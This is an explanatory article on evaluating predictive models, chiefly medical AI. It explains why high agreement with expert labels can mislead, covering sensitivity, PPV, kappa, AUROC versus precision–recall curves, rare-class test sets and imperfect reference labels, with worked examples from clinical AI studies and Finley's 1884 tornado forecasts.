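# Accuracy and usefulness in predictive models: why high agreement with experts does not make a deployable tool

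## What an agreement rate says, and what it leaves out

A predictive model is a procedure, now usually a computer program, that uses known facts about a case to estimate something not yet known about it, such as whether a patient has a blood clot or whether a message is spam. Most medical specialties have many such models. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, a guideline for reviews of clinical models, divides them into diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is already present, and prognostic models, which estimate whether it will occur. The Wells score for suspected deep vein thrombosis is a diagnostic model, and QRISK3, which estimates a person's risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years, is a prognostic one.

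People who build or sell a model often sum up its quality by its agreement rate, the share of cases in which its output matches a human expert's answer. Some studies call this concordance. The rate is simple to understand and fairly easy to collect, but it measures less than many readers suppose. A hospital may have no use for a model that matches the experts in nearly every case, and a model can be well worth having even if it often disagrees with them.

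### How a model gets its score

Developers fit a model to some past cases with known answers and hold back the rest, because a model with enough adjustable parts can reproduce the answers it was fitted to and still fail on new cases. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, used US survey responses from 2015 to 2019 to build models that identify people who have ever misused prescription opioids. They fitted the models on about 70% of the data, used another 15% to choose settings, and kept the last 15% for the final score. These held-out cases still come from the same population as the training cases. It is harder for a model to pass a test on people from another place or time, which Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, call external validation.

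Scoring also needs a reference standard to compare results against. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, defines this as the best available way of establishing whether a condition is present. It can be a biopsy, a laboratory culture, or a later event such as a heart attack. Very often it is a set of labels assigned by a specialist or panel, since a panel can label a thousand scans long before the patients' outcomes are known. Where no accepted reference standard exists and nobody can construct one, the FDA recommends that manufacturers report agreement and avoid accuracy terms, because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

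### One table, several measures

Suppose a model has read 1,000 held-out scans and a panel of specialists has labelled the same scans. Take every label as true for the moment. The results fit in a two-by-two table:

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model flags the scan** | 70 true positives | 45 false positives | 115 |
| **Model does not flag it** | 30 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 885 |
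| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model and the panel give the same answer in 70 + 855 = 925 cases, so the agreement rate is 92.5%. If every label is correct, this is also the model's accuracy, the share of cases in which its output is correct.

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of cases with the condition that the model flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the model does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Both are calculated from cases whose true status is known, but a doctor looking at a flagged scan does not yet know whether the patient has the condition. The doctor needs the positive predictive value (PPV, or precision), which is the share of flagged cases that have the condition. Here it is 70 of 115, or about 61%, and it would be lower if the condition were rarer.

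The agreement rate does not show how many errors are missed cases and how many are false alarms. The model above made 75 errors. Its agreement rate would be 92.5% whether it missed 70 cases and raised 5 false alarms or missed 5 and raised 70, but its sensitivity would be 30% with 70 missed cases and 95% with 5. For this reason, the FDA discourages reporting overall agreement alone. A real example is the most accurate of the opioid models that Washton and Toma built, which was right in 86.7% of cases but missed 61.5% of the people it was meant to identify.

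Kappa measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance, given how often each flags a scan. In the table, a model that flagged 115 scans at random would agree with the panel 80.8% of the time. The actual model covers about three-fifths of the distance from there to perfect agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.61. Like the agreement rate, kappa is a single number that does not separate misses from false alarms.

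All of these figures depend on a cut-off. Most models return a score or a risk, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a flag. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not need a cut-off. Pairing each of the 100 scans that have the condition with each of the 900 that do not gives 90,000 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the scan with the condition has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

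### Matching experts, being right, doing good

Readers often take a headline figure like 92.5% to mean that the model matches experts, that it is right, and that using it does good. A hypothetical case shows how the first can be true without the second. An emergency department sees 200 people with sore wrists, and its radiologists find a fracture on the X-rays of 12. A model flags the same 12 people and no others, so its agreement rate is 100%. MRI scans then reveal eight more fractures, so the radiologists and the model both missed eight of the 20.

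The developers now train a new version on the MRI results, and it finds all 20 fractures from the X-rays with no false alarms. But the department still splints every sore wrist and scans it again ten days later, so the new version doesn't change any patient's care.

Localio and Goodman (2012), in *Beyond the Usual Prediction Accuracy Metrics*, judge a tool's usefulness by whether people are better or worse off if clinicians use it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that a model can harm the patients whose treatment it guides even if it still predicts well after deployment.

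In *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025) tested Doctronic, their company's AI system, which interviews patients by chat and writes up diagnoses and a treatment plan. In 500 urgent-care visits, the patient dealt first with the system and then with a clinician over video. The system's treatment plan was compatible with the clinician's in 99.2% of visits, and their leading diagnoses matched in 81%.

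Two features of the design make the 99.2% hard to interpret. The clinicians received the system's notes before meeting the patient, so some of the agreement may reflect the notes' influence. The study also used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to determine what counted as compatible. GPT-4 rated the paired notes only 6.1 out of 10 on average for clinical similarity, so the agreement rate depends a good deal on how loosely one defines a match.

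The study contains some evidence on who was right. A physician reviewed the 97 pairs in which the judge had found no match on the leading diagnosis. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in 9, found the same diagnosis after all in 36, and could not decide in 17. These results are encouraging for the system, but they come from one reviewer, who could tell which notes came from the AI, and the review left out the pairs that the judge had matched. In its guidance, the FDA warns against estimating accuracy this way, because both sides can agree and be wrong.

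Doctronic's website nonetheless describes the result as "99% Accuracy". The company's *Prescription refills* page says that board-certified clinicians agreed with the system's plans in 99.2% of cases, although the study measured agreement by having a language model compare two sets of notes. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the figures convinced two of the study's authors that the system could renew prescriptions safely, which is a different task. It also reports that the figures impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, which announced a partnership with the company in January 2026.

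According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, reviewing physicians in that pilot agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew over five months, and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. The agreement rate is a sensible measure while a physician still checks every recommendation, as in the pilot's first phase, but it does not show whether patients fare better. In April, the state's medical licensing board had asked for the programme to be suspended, arguing that renewals require fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and drug interactions.

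### When a lower figure goes with a better tool

Low agreement doesn't prove that a model is bad either. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 virtual urgent-care visits in which an AI system from K Health had made recommendations. The system and the physician agreed in only 56.8% of visits, but agreement required the diagnosis group, the drug and its dose, the laboratory tests and the referrals all to match. Physician adjudicators rated the AI's advice optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. The adjudicators knew which advice was which, and K Health paid for the study and supplied staff for the adjudication, so the ten-point lead deserves some caution. Even so, the low agreement rate is not evidence against the system, because a model has to disagree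 with physicians to improve on their decisions. Nor does comparing 56.8% with Doctronic's 99.2% show that K Health's system is worse, because the two studies counted such different things as a match.

A model can become more useful while its accuracy falls. In the example of the 1,000 scans, lowering the cut-off lets the model catch 95 of the 100 cases, but with 250 false alarms. Accuracy drops from 92.5% to 74.5%, and there are about eight extra false alarms for each of the 25 extra cases caught. The less accurate setting is still better if a false alarm means a ten-minute check and a miss means an untreated cancer.

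Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give a real example where following up a flagged case is a serious undertaking. ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The team applied it to 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and flagged everyone with an estimated risk of 10% or more for advanced surgery. That cut-off means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour that gets one. ADNEX missed 20 of the 434 malignant tumours, and its accuracy was 79%.

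However, its estimates were too low, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When the team corrected the estimates to fit the observed frequencies, accuracy at the same 10% cut-off fell ten points to 69%. The percentages imply 13 more malignant tumours caught and 105 more false alarms, or about eight false alarms for each extra tumour caught, just inside the limit of nine. Net benefit, which credits true positives and subtracts false positives according to their relative harm, stayed level (0.443 before, 0.444 after). The team fitted and evaluated the correction on the same women, so this is an illustration rather than a test of a new model. It still shows that accuracy can fall while the risk estimates improve and the decisions get no worse.

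### Which measures to report

The example comes from *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (The Lancet Digital Health, December 2025), a review of 32 measures. Van Calster and colleagues sort the measures into five groups and judge each measure by two criteria. It should be "proper", meaning that a model with wrong probabilities cannot be expected to outscore one with the correct probabilities. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the consequences of errors in a principled way. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and F1 meets neither. F1 is a kind of average of PPV and sensitivity that ignores true negatives.

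| Group | Question | Recommended | Advised against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do cases with the condition get higher risks than cases without it? | AUROC | Partial AUROC (only a stretch of the curve); area under the precision–recall curve |
| Calibration | Do predicted risks match observed frequencies? | Calibration plot | None |
| Overall performance | How close do the predicted risks come to what happened? | Plot of predicted risks for each outcome | Discrimination slope (difference in average risk between the two outcomes); mean absolute prediction error |
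| Classification | Are the flags correct at a given cut-off? | None | Accuracy; balanced accuracy (mean of sensitivity and specificity); Youden index (their sum minus 1); diagnostic odds ratio; kappa; F1; Matthews correlation coefficient |
| Clinical utility | Do the flags lead to better decisions? | Net benefit with a decision curve, or expected cost with a cost curve | None |

Van Calster and colleagues do not recommend accuracy as a performance measure, and an agreement rate is calculated the same way, with expert labels in place of the truth. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each, but a 10% cut-off implies that the miss is nine times as bad. A model with better probabilities can therefore have lower accuracy, as ADNEX illustrates. Van Calster and colleagues accept sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures if they are reported together. They also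 accept positive predictive value if it is reported with negative predictive value, its counterpart for unflagged cases.

None of the recommended measures is enough on its own. If someone divided every ADNEX risk by 100, the AUROC would stay at 0.91 because the order of the patients would not change, but no woman would reach the 10% cut-off. A calibration plot would show the error clearly. Van Calster and colleagues also hold that no AUROC, however high, is enough to call a model useful.

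Their advice concerns yes-or-no outcomes and medical decisions. They leave open which measures suit tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where it is unclear what counts as a true negative. All 32 measures also depend on the reference standard being correct. If the experts' labels are wrong, a calibration plot and an agreement rate both compare the model's output with wrong answers.

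## Rare cases: how the common class inflates the score

Even when every label is correct, an agreement rate can mislead if one answer is far more common than the other. Meteorologists found this out in 1884. That spring Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he stated whether conditions in each district favoured tornadoes, and he later checked his forecasts against reports of funnel clouds. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results for March to May:

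| | Tornado reported | No tornado reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. He published percentages of this kind in July 1884. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could do better without looking at a weather map. A forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

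Gilbert's figure is an always-negative baseline, the accuracy of never flagging a case, which equals the share of cases without the condition. If one case in a hundred has the condition, the baseline is 99%, and a model with 97% accuracy makes three times as many errors as never flagging a case would.

Finley's forecasts were still more useful than the baseline. He warned of 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a sensitivity of 55%, while the baseline would have warned of none. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. His accuracy score doesn't reflect this because nearly all of his correct forecasts were of quiet weather. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, reports that he scored 100% in some districts for all three months, but anyone who never forecasts a tornado will also score 100% in a district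 that has none.

### What the critics proposed

Gilbert suggested leaving out the occasions when Finley forecast no tornado and none came. That leaves 123 occasions with a warning, a tornado or both. Finley had 28 hits among them, a score of 0.228. Tornadoes came on 1.8% of all occasions, so 100 warnings issued at random would have hit about 1.8 times. To allow for luck, Gilbert subtracted 1.8 from both 28 and 123, which lowers the score to 0.216.

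In November the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure. He imagined a forecaster who is infallible some of the time and guesses the rest of the time, and worked out how often the forecaster would have to be infallible to produce Finley's table. This equals the share of tornadoes that Finley caught minus the share of quiet occasions on which he gave a false alarm, or 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. It is now called the Youden index, and is one of the measures that Van Calster and colleagues advise against. Finley's 72 false alarms made up most of his warnings, but they barely lower the index because there were so many quiet occasions.

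The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure in December that gave Finley 0.142. In 1888 he derived another by applying Gilbert's correction for chance to both kinds of correct forecast, and it gave Finley 0.355. But he thought it was a mistake to average success on tornadoes with success on quiet weather, as this measure did, and wrote that correcting such percentages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

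### Kappa and its paradox

Murphy points out that Doolittle's second formula is identical to the Heidke skill score, which meteorologists named after a 1926 paper. It is also identical to kappa for a two-by-two table.

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Finley forecast a tornado on 3.57% of occasions, and one occurred on 1.82%. If his forecasts had been unrelated to the weather, he would have correctly forecast a tornado on 0.06% of occasions and correctly forecast no tornado on 94.68%, so chance agreement is 94.74%. His actual agreement was 96.61%, which gives a kappa of (96.61 − 94.74) / (100 − 94.74), or about 0.36, compared with zero for a forecaster who never predicts a tornado.

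Kappa thus removes the credit for the common answer, but it can be near zero for two raters who almost always agree. Suppose two doctors look at the same 100 scans and each flags five, with none in common. They agree on the other 90, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. If each flags 50 scans, with 45 in common, they again agree on 90, but chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.80.

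Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*. They had a language model, GPT-5.2, tag health questions by risk, intent and topic, and asked two physicians to rate how reasonable the tags were on a five-point scale. The physicians gave identical scores in 83–87% of cases, depending on the kind of tag, and were within one point of each other in 94–97%, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. The team attributes the low kappa to the "kappa paradox" and concludes that the consensus was genuine.

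That is only partly convincing. The physicians gave a score of three or lower in just 3–7% of judgements, so two people who gave high scores almost regardless of the tag would have agreed about as often. The low kappa doesn't show that the physicians often disagreed, but their high agreement is weak evidence that they would have identified the same bad tags, because there were hardly any.

In the same study, GPT-5.2 and a second language model, Claude Opus 4.5, independently tagged 4,967 questions. They agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a question needed clarification, with a kappa of 0.17, and 92.3% of the time on whom the question was about, with a kappa of 0.89. These kappas imply chance agreement of about 91% for the first tag and 30% for the second. The two results look equivalent if only the agreement rates are reported, but the low kappa for clarification, reported alone, would wrongly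 suggest that the models often disagreed.

The remedy is to publish the four counts in the table. If there is a reference standard, readers can use them to calculate sensitivity and PPV, which are 55% and 28% for Finley's forecasts. If neither rater is the standard, readers can use Gilbert's first measure, which is the share of cases flagged by either rater that both flagged. For the two doctors, that is 0 of 10 in the first example and 45 of 55 in the second.

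### Why most flags can be false

In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, 61% of flagged scans had the condition. A short formula shows how that share changes with prevalence. Among all cases, the proportion of true positives is sensitivity × prevalence, and the proportion of false positives is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). PPV is the first divided by the sum of the two:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

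Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At 50% prevalence the formula gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. At 1% prevalence it gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. The table shows what happens to 100,000 cases:

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | PPV | Accuracy | Always-negative baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 92.5% | 50% |
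| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% | 94.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% | 94.95% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 94.995% | 99.9% |

Accuracy rises as the flags become less trustworthy. It moves towards the specificity, because nearly every case is now one without the condition.

The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. This model flags 90% of cases with the condition and 5% of those without it, so a flag multiplies the odds of the condition by 90/5 = 18. At 1% prevalence, odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is the 15% in the table. For half of the flags to be right at that prevalence, the model would have to flag only 0.9% of cases without the condition, a specificity of 99.1%. The same arithmetic applies to hospital sepsis alerts and to filters for rare kinds of harmful text.

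The table uses the same sensitivity and specificity however rare the condition is. In practice both often change, because a clinic where a disease is rare may also see milder cases of it.

### AUROC and the precision–recall curve

AUROC does not reflect any of this. It is the share of pairs, one case with the condition and one without, that the model ranks correctly. Making the condition rarer means adding cases without it. If these resemble the ones already there, the model is as likely as before to rank a random pair correctly, so AUROC stays the same. But 5% of the added cases become false alarms, so PPV falls. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give an example in which AUROC is 0.934 at both 50% and 5% prevalence, while PPV drops from 94.4% to 47.2%.

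Many researchers therefore prefer the precision–recall curve for rare conditions. The curve behind AUROC plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) at every possible cut-off. The precision–recall curve instead plots PPV, which machine learning calls precision, against sensitivity, which it calls recall. The area under this curve, AUPRC, is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity, and a common way of calculating it is called average precision. Random guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC at any prevalence, but its AUPRC equals the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.4 can be poor in one data set and excellent in another.

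Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that the ROC curve misleads readers who misinterpret specificity, and they recommend the precision-recall curve instead. A false positive rate of 5% looks small on a plot, but in the last row of the table it means 4,995 false alarms and 90 true ones. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the same advice because a large number of negatives keeps the false positive rate low even when there are many false positives.

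Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, think it is a misunderstanding that rare positives inflate AUROC. They simulated three models of differing skill on 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each model's typical AUROC was the same at all three ratios. AUPRC changed drastically, and neither subtracting the prevalence from it nor dividing it by the prevalence made it comparable across data sets. In another of their simulations, the same point on the ROC curve corresponded to a PPV of 0.87 at one ratio and 0.39 at another. On this view, AUPRC, unlike AUROC, describes the model together with one particular data set.

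McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that correcting any one misordered pair of neighbouring cases raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more if the pair has high scores. Suppose a model ranks ten cases, and the two with the condition come second and sixth. AUROC is 0.69 and average precision, which estimates AUPRC, is 0.42. Moving the case in second place to first raises AUROC to 0.75 and average precision to 0.67. Moving the case in sixth place to fifth instead also raises AUROC to 0.75, but raises average precision only to 0.45.

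The choice between AUPRC and AUROC depends on which errors matter. AUPRC suits a chemist who can test only the most promising molecules and so cares about the top of the list. In cancer screening, the dangerous errors are cancers that get low scores, so McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC. They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which the condition is more common. In simulations where 5% of one group and 1% of another had the condition, choosing models by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group. On four real data sets, the effect was weaker and inconsistent. Their search found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for rare conditions, 167 of which cited no source for the claim.

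Both sides accept the same arithmetic, and much of their dispute comes from having different purposes. Saito and Rehmsmeier are concerned with what a reader infers from a plot, and they have a point, since a ward can't tell from an AUROC of 0.93 how many of its alarms will be false. McDermott and colleagues are concerned with choosing between models, and rarity alone is no reason to switch measures for that. *Resolving power* (2023) adds a statistical drawback, which is that the precision–recall curve is hard to estimate precisely when the sample is small and the condition rare, the same situation in which people recommend it.

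Neither area shows how many false alarms a particular user will face. To show that, a report needs to give the PPV at the sensitivity the job requires, calculated for the prevalence the user expects.

### How many rare cases the test holds

A very large test set can still contain hardly any cases of the condition. In *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, Altman (2026) built a detector for a heart-tracing pattern that reveals an extra electrical pathway and, in some patients, a risk of sudden death. Two public collections supplied 66,951 recordings, of which 142 carried the label for this pattern. The final test set contained 6,713 recordings, including 14 with the label. The detector found eight of the 14 and raised three false alarms. Its accuracy was 99.87%, while calling every recording negative would have scored 99.79%.

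What do eight out of 14, or nine out of ten, establish about a model's sensitivity? The usual answer is a 95% confidence interval. Suppose there are ten positives and the model finds nine. If its true sensitivity were about 55%, it would find nine or more only 2.5% of the time, so 55% is the lower limit. The same reasoning from the other side puts the upper limit at 99.7%. A result of "90% sensitivity" is thus compatible with a model that misses almost half of all cases and with one that misses almost none. The interval narrows slowly as positives accumulate:

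| Positives in the test set | Found by the model | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

The number of positive cases needed depends on the claim. If a model finds 90% of them, it takes about 70 cases to rule out a true sensitivity below 80%, and about 140 to estimate the sensitivity to within five percentage points. A model that finds ten out of ten could still have a true sensitivity of 69%, and it would have to find 72 out of 72 to rule out a sensitivity below 95%.

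Extra negatives don't narrow the interval for sensitivity, but researchers have to collect them to find enough positives. At 1% prevalence, finding 140 positives takes about 14,000 cases. At the prevalence in Altman's data, it takes about 66,000, which is nearly every case in the two collections and leaves almost none for building the detector. The detector found eight of 14 positives, which gives an interval for sensitivity from 29% to 82%. The AUROC was 0.950 (interval 0.89 to 1.00), and the average precision was 0.595 (interval 0.35 to 0.85).

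Having few positives also makes it hard to compare models. An earlier benchmark had reported an AUROC of 0.855 for the same pattern, and another study later adopted that figure as its target. Altman traced it to a test with eight positives and no confidence interval, so he did not claim that 0.950 was an improvement. Among his own models, a neural network had the highest average precision on the 14 test cases, but he kept a detector that had done better on the 115 positives in the development data, by 0.717 to 0.651. A third collection had 10,344 recordings but only two positives, so he could use it only to check for false alarms.

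The count should include only independent cases. Baygin and colleagues note that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 cases if the claim is about how a model will perform on new people. By the same logic, ten photographs of one tumour count as one positive case.

### Artificially balanced test sets

One way to get more positive cases is to collect them deliberately. This is valid for estimating sensitivity, which uses only positive cases, and specificity, which uses only negative ones, provided the added cases are as hard as those in ordinary practice. But PPV, accuracy and AUPRC depend on the proportion of positive cases, so if the condition is rare, their values on a balanced test set won't hold in clinics.

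RARE25, a competition to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, measured the size of this effect. Barrett's oesophagus is an altered lining of the gullet that occasionally turns into cancer, so patients have regular endoscopies to catch it early. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 11 teams. The full test set contained 3,232 images with early cancerous changes and 23,176 without, a prevalence of about 12%. The best model had an AUROC of 0.920, but at the cut-off that caught 90% of the abnormal images, about a third of the images it flagged were abnormal (a PPV of 32%).

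The organisers then resampled the test set to one abnormal image per 100 normal ones, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance. At the same sensitivity, the same model's PPV fell to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each true one, and every other team did worse. The published counts imply that the model flagged about 27% of normal images. At the new ratio, that rate gives a PPV of 3.3%, so prevalence accounts for nearly all of the drop. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal images, the same formula gives 77%. A 2015 competition on the same condition used such a set, with 100 images of each kind.

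One RARE25 team reported 97.25% accuracy on images held back from training. The team's other figures imply that 32 of the 619 images were abnormal, and that the model found 21 of those and raised six false alarms. A model that never flagged anything would have scored 94.8%. When the team lowered the cut-off to catch 90% of the abnormal images, the share of flagged images that were abnormal (PPV) fell from 78% to 9%, even though abnormal images were about five times as common in that set as the organisers expect in routine surveillance.

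Jaspers and colleagues conclude that studies of surveillance tools should always report PPV at the sensitivity clinicians need, together with its uncertainty. If the developers of a model tested on a balanced set have published its sensitivity and specificity, a hospital can combine them with its local prevalence to calculate its own PPV. The model's risk estimates need a similar correction, because training on a balanced set makes them far too high. The winning team made this correction by adjusting its scores for a ratio of one in a hundred.

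## When the yardstick is an expert's opinion

Most of the calculations so far assume the labels are correct. But specialists make mistakes and disagree with one another, so a model's score depends partly on how the developers obtained the labels.

### How developers obtain labels

The simplest way to label cases is to have one specialist read each one, but then that reader's mistakes and habits count as correct answers. A panel vote removes some of the mistakes. If each reader labels 85% of cases correctly and the readers err independently, a majority of three is right in about 94% of cases and a majority of five in about 97%.

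The same model scores differently depending on how many readers set the reference. A model that is right in 90% of cases, and whose errors are unrelated to the readers' errors, will match a single reader in 78% of cases, a majority of three in 85% and a majority of five in 88%. But voting removes only the errors that readers make independently. If a fracture is too faint for radiologists to notice, a bigger panel will miss it too.

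Many teams save effort through adjudication. Two specialists read every case, and a third decides any they disagree on. If the three are equally skilled and work independently, the labels are as accurate as those from a majority vote of all three. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that an adjudicator's answer is only one more opinion, because another adjudicator might have decided differently. The adjudicator also never sees the cases on which the first two readers make the same mistake.

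None of these methods is practical for hundreds of thousands of images, so the large public collections of chest X-rays rely on software that extracts labels from the reports radiologists wrote at the time. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe errors in these labels. The software can overlook a negation, and some collections turn a doubt such as "cannot exclude effusion" into a yes or no. A report also covers all the images from one examination, so an image can get a label for something visible only in another view. In one example, a patient with lymphoma and a fever had an X-ray to check for pneumonia. The radiologist saw nothing to suggest it, but the software labelled the image as pneumonia.

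Rafferty and Rajan also had two board-certified radiologists review a sample of labels from two of these collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The radiologists disagreed with a substantial share of the labels. Some of these disagreements may be ordinary differences of opinion between radiologists, but others are probably due to mistakes by the software. A model trained on such labels can learn to repeat the mistakes, which are then scored as correct if the same software labelled the test images.

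Developers also have to decide what to do with cases on which the experts disagree, and some leave them out. Suppose a panel agrees on 800 of 1,000 cases and splits on 200, and a model matches the final label in 95% of the agreed cases and 65% of the split ones. Its agreement rate is 95% if the developers leave out the split cases and 89% if they include them, but a clinic using the model can't leave them out.

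### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose a model agrees with an expert's labels on 95% of yes/no cases, and 90% of those labels are true. In 1,000 cases, the model disagrees with 50 labels, and 100 labels are false. The model is right when it agrees with a true label or disagrees with a false one, so its accuracy depends on how many of the 50 disagreements fall on false labels.

If all 50 do, the model matches all 900 true labels and corrects 50 of the false ones, so it is right in 950 cases, or 95%. If none do, the model departs from 50 true labels and repeats all 100 false ones, so it is right in 850 cases, or 85%. In general, if d is the share of all cases in which the model disagrees with a false label,

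accuracy = A + L − 1 + 2d

The value of d cannot be larger than the share of disagreements (1 − A) or the share of false labels (1 − L), and when A and L are both high it can be as low as zero. Accuracy therefore lies between A + L − 1 and 1 − |A − L|. For a model with 95% agreement, the range is:

| Share of labels that are true | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
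| 99% | 94% | 96% |
| 95% | 90% | 100% |
| 90% | 85% | 95% |
| 80% | 75% | 85% |

Agreement is close to accuracy when the labels are very good, but high agreement with poor labels is a bad sign. A flawless model would match only 80% of the labels in the last row, so a model that matches 95% of them must be repeating most of the experts' mistakes.

Shared errors raise agreement without making the model more accurate. Suppose a model and an expert are each right in 90% of cases. If they never err on the same case, they agree 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time, and if they make exactly the same errors, they agree 100% of the time. Errors can overlap because the model learned from the same experts' labels, or because the experts saw the model's output first, as the clinicians in the Doctronic study did. The image may also mislead both the model and the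 expert.

### Images that mislead both

In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models and dermatologists have trouble with the same images. They trained neural networks of five designs to sort magnified photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses, then scored each network on images it had not been trained on. All five designs misclassified the same 823 images. If each network's errors had been spread randomly across the images, the five designs would have shared between zero and three.

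Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 images that the networks had got wrong and 80 that every network had got right, without seeing the labels. Their majority diagnosis was correct for 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others, and they agreed less with one another on the difficult ones. Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation, because a laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed 245 of the 254 difficult-image labels that the team could trace to a source. Poor image quality explains part of the result, since the dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose.

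Cino and colleagues left uncertain answers and images without a majority diagnosis out of these figures. Their published counts cover 152 of the 190 difficult images and 74 of the 80 others, so most of the omitted images were difficult ones. Counting every omitted image as a miss would lower the dermatologists' scores to 24% on the difficult images and 61% on the others. The gap is large either way, though the two groups of images also contained different mixtures of diagnoses.

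If dermatologists' opinions had been the reference standard here, many of the networks' errors could have counted as correct answers. How many would depend on the number of possible answers. When a network and a dermatologist are both wrong on a yes/no question, such as whether a lesion is cancerous, their answers always match, so the network's error would count as correct. With eight possible diagnoses, they could choose different wrong ones, and the network's error would still count as an error.

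### When five radiologists disagree

Scoring a weak model against the majority vote of experts can also make it look like an expert. Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert that five radiologists had independently labelled for findings such as an enlarged heart. They took the majority answer as the reference standard and compared it with the answers of three other radiologists and four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

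In a simple model of expert scores, if 60% of radiologists would give the majority answer on each case, another radiologist should match it about 60% of the time. That radiologist has about a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 such cases. If 90% of radiologists would give the majority answer, the chance is 99%. A low score may therefore reflect disagreement over the labels rather than the radiologist's lack of skill.

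The results fitted this closely. The three further radiologists matched the vote in 95% of cases where it was nearly or fully unanimous, and in 63% of cases where it was 3–2, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For medical devices visible on the X-ray, such as tubes, the radiologists' F1 score was 0.98 on the unanimous cases, more than 0.22 above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the 3–2 cases it fell to 0.72, below the four AI models' average of 0.76.

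Combining all the cases hides the radiologists' lead. Earlier studies of CheXpert reported an F1 of 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists, and concluded that the model performed at expert level. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, so readers can see how a model performs where the labels are reliable.

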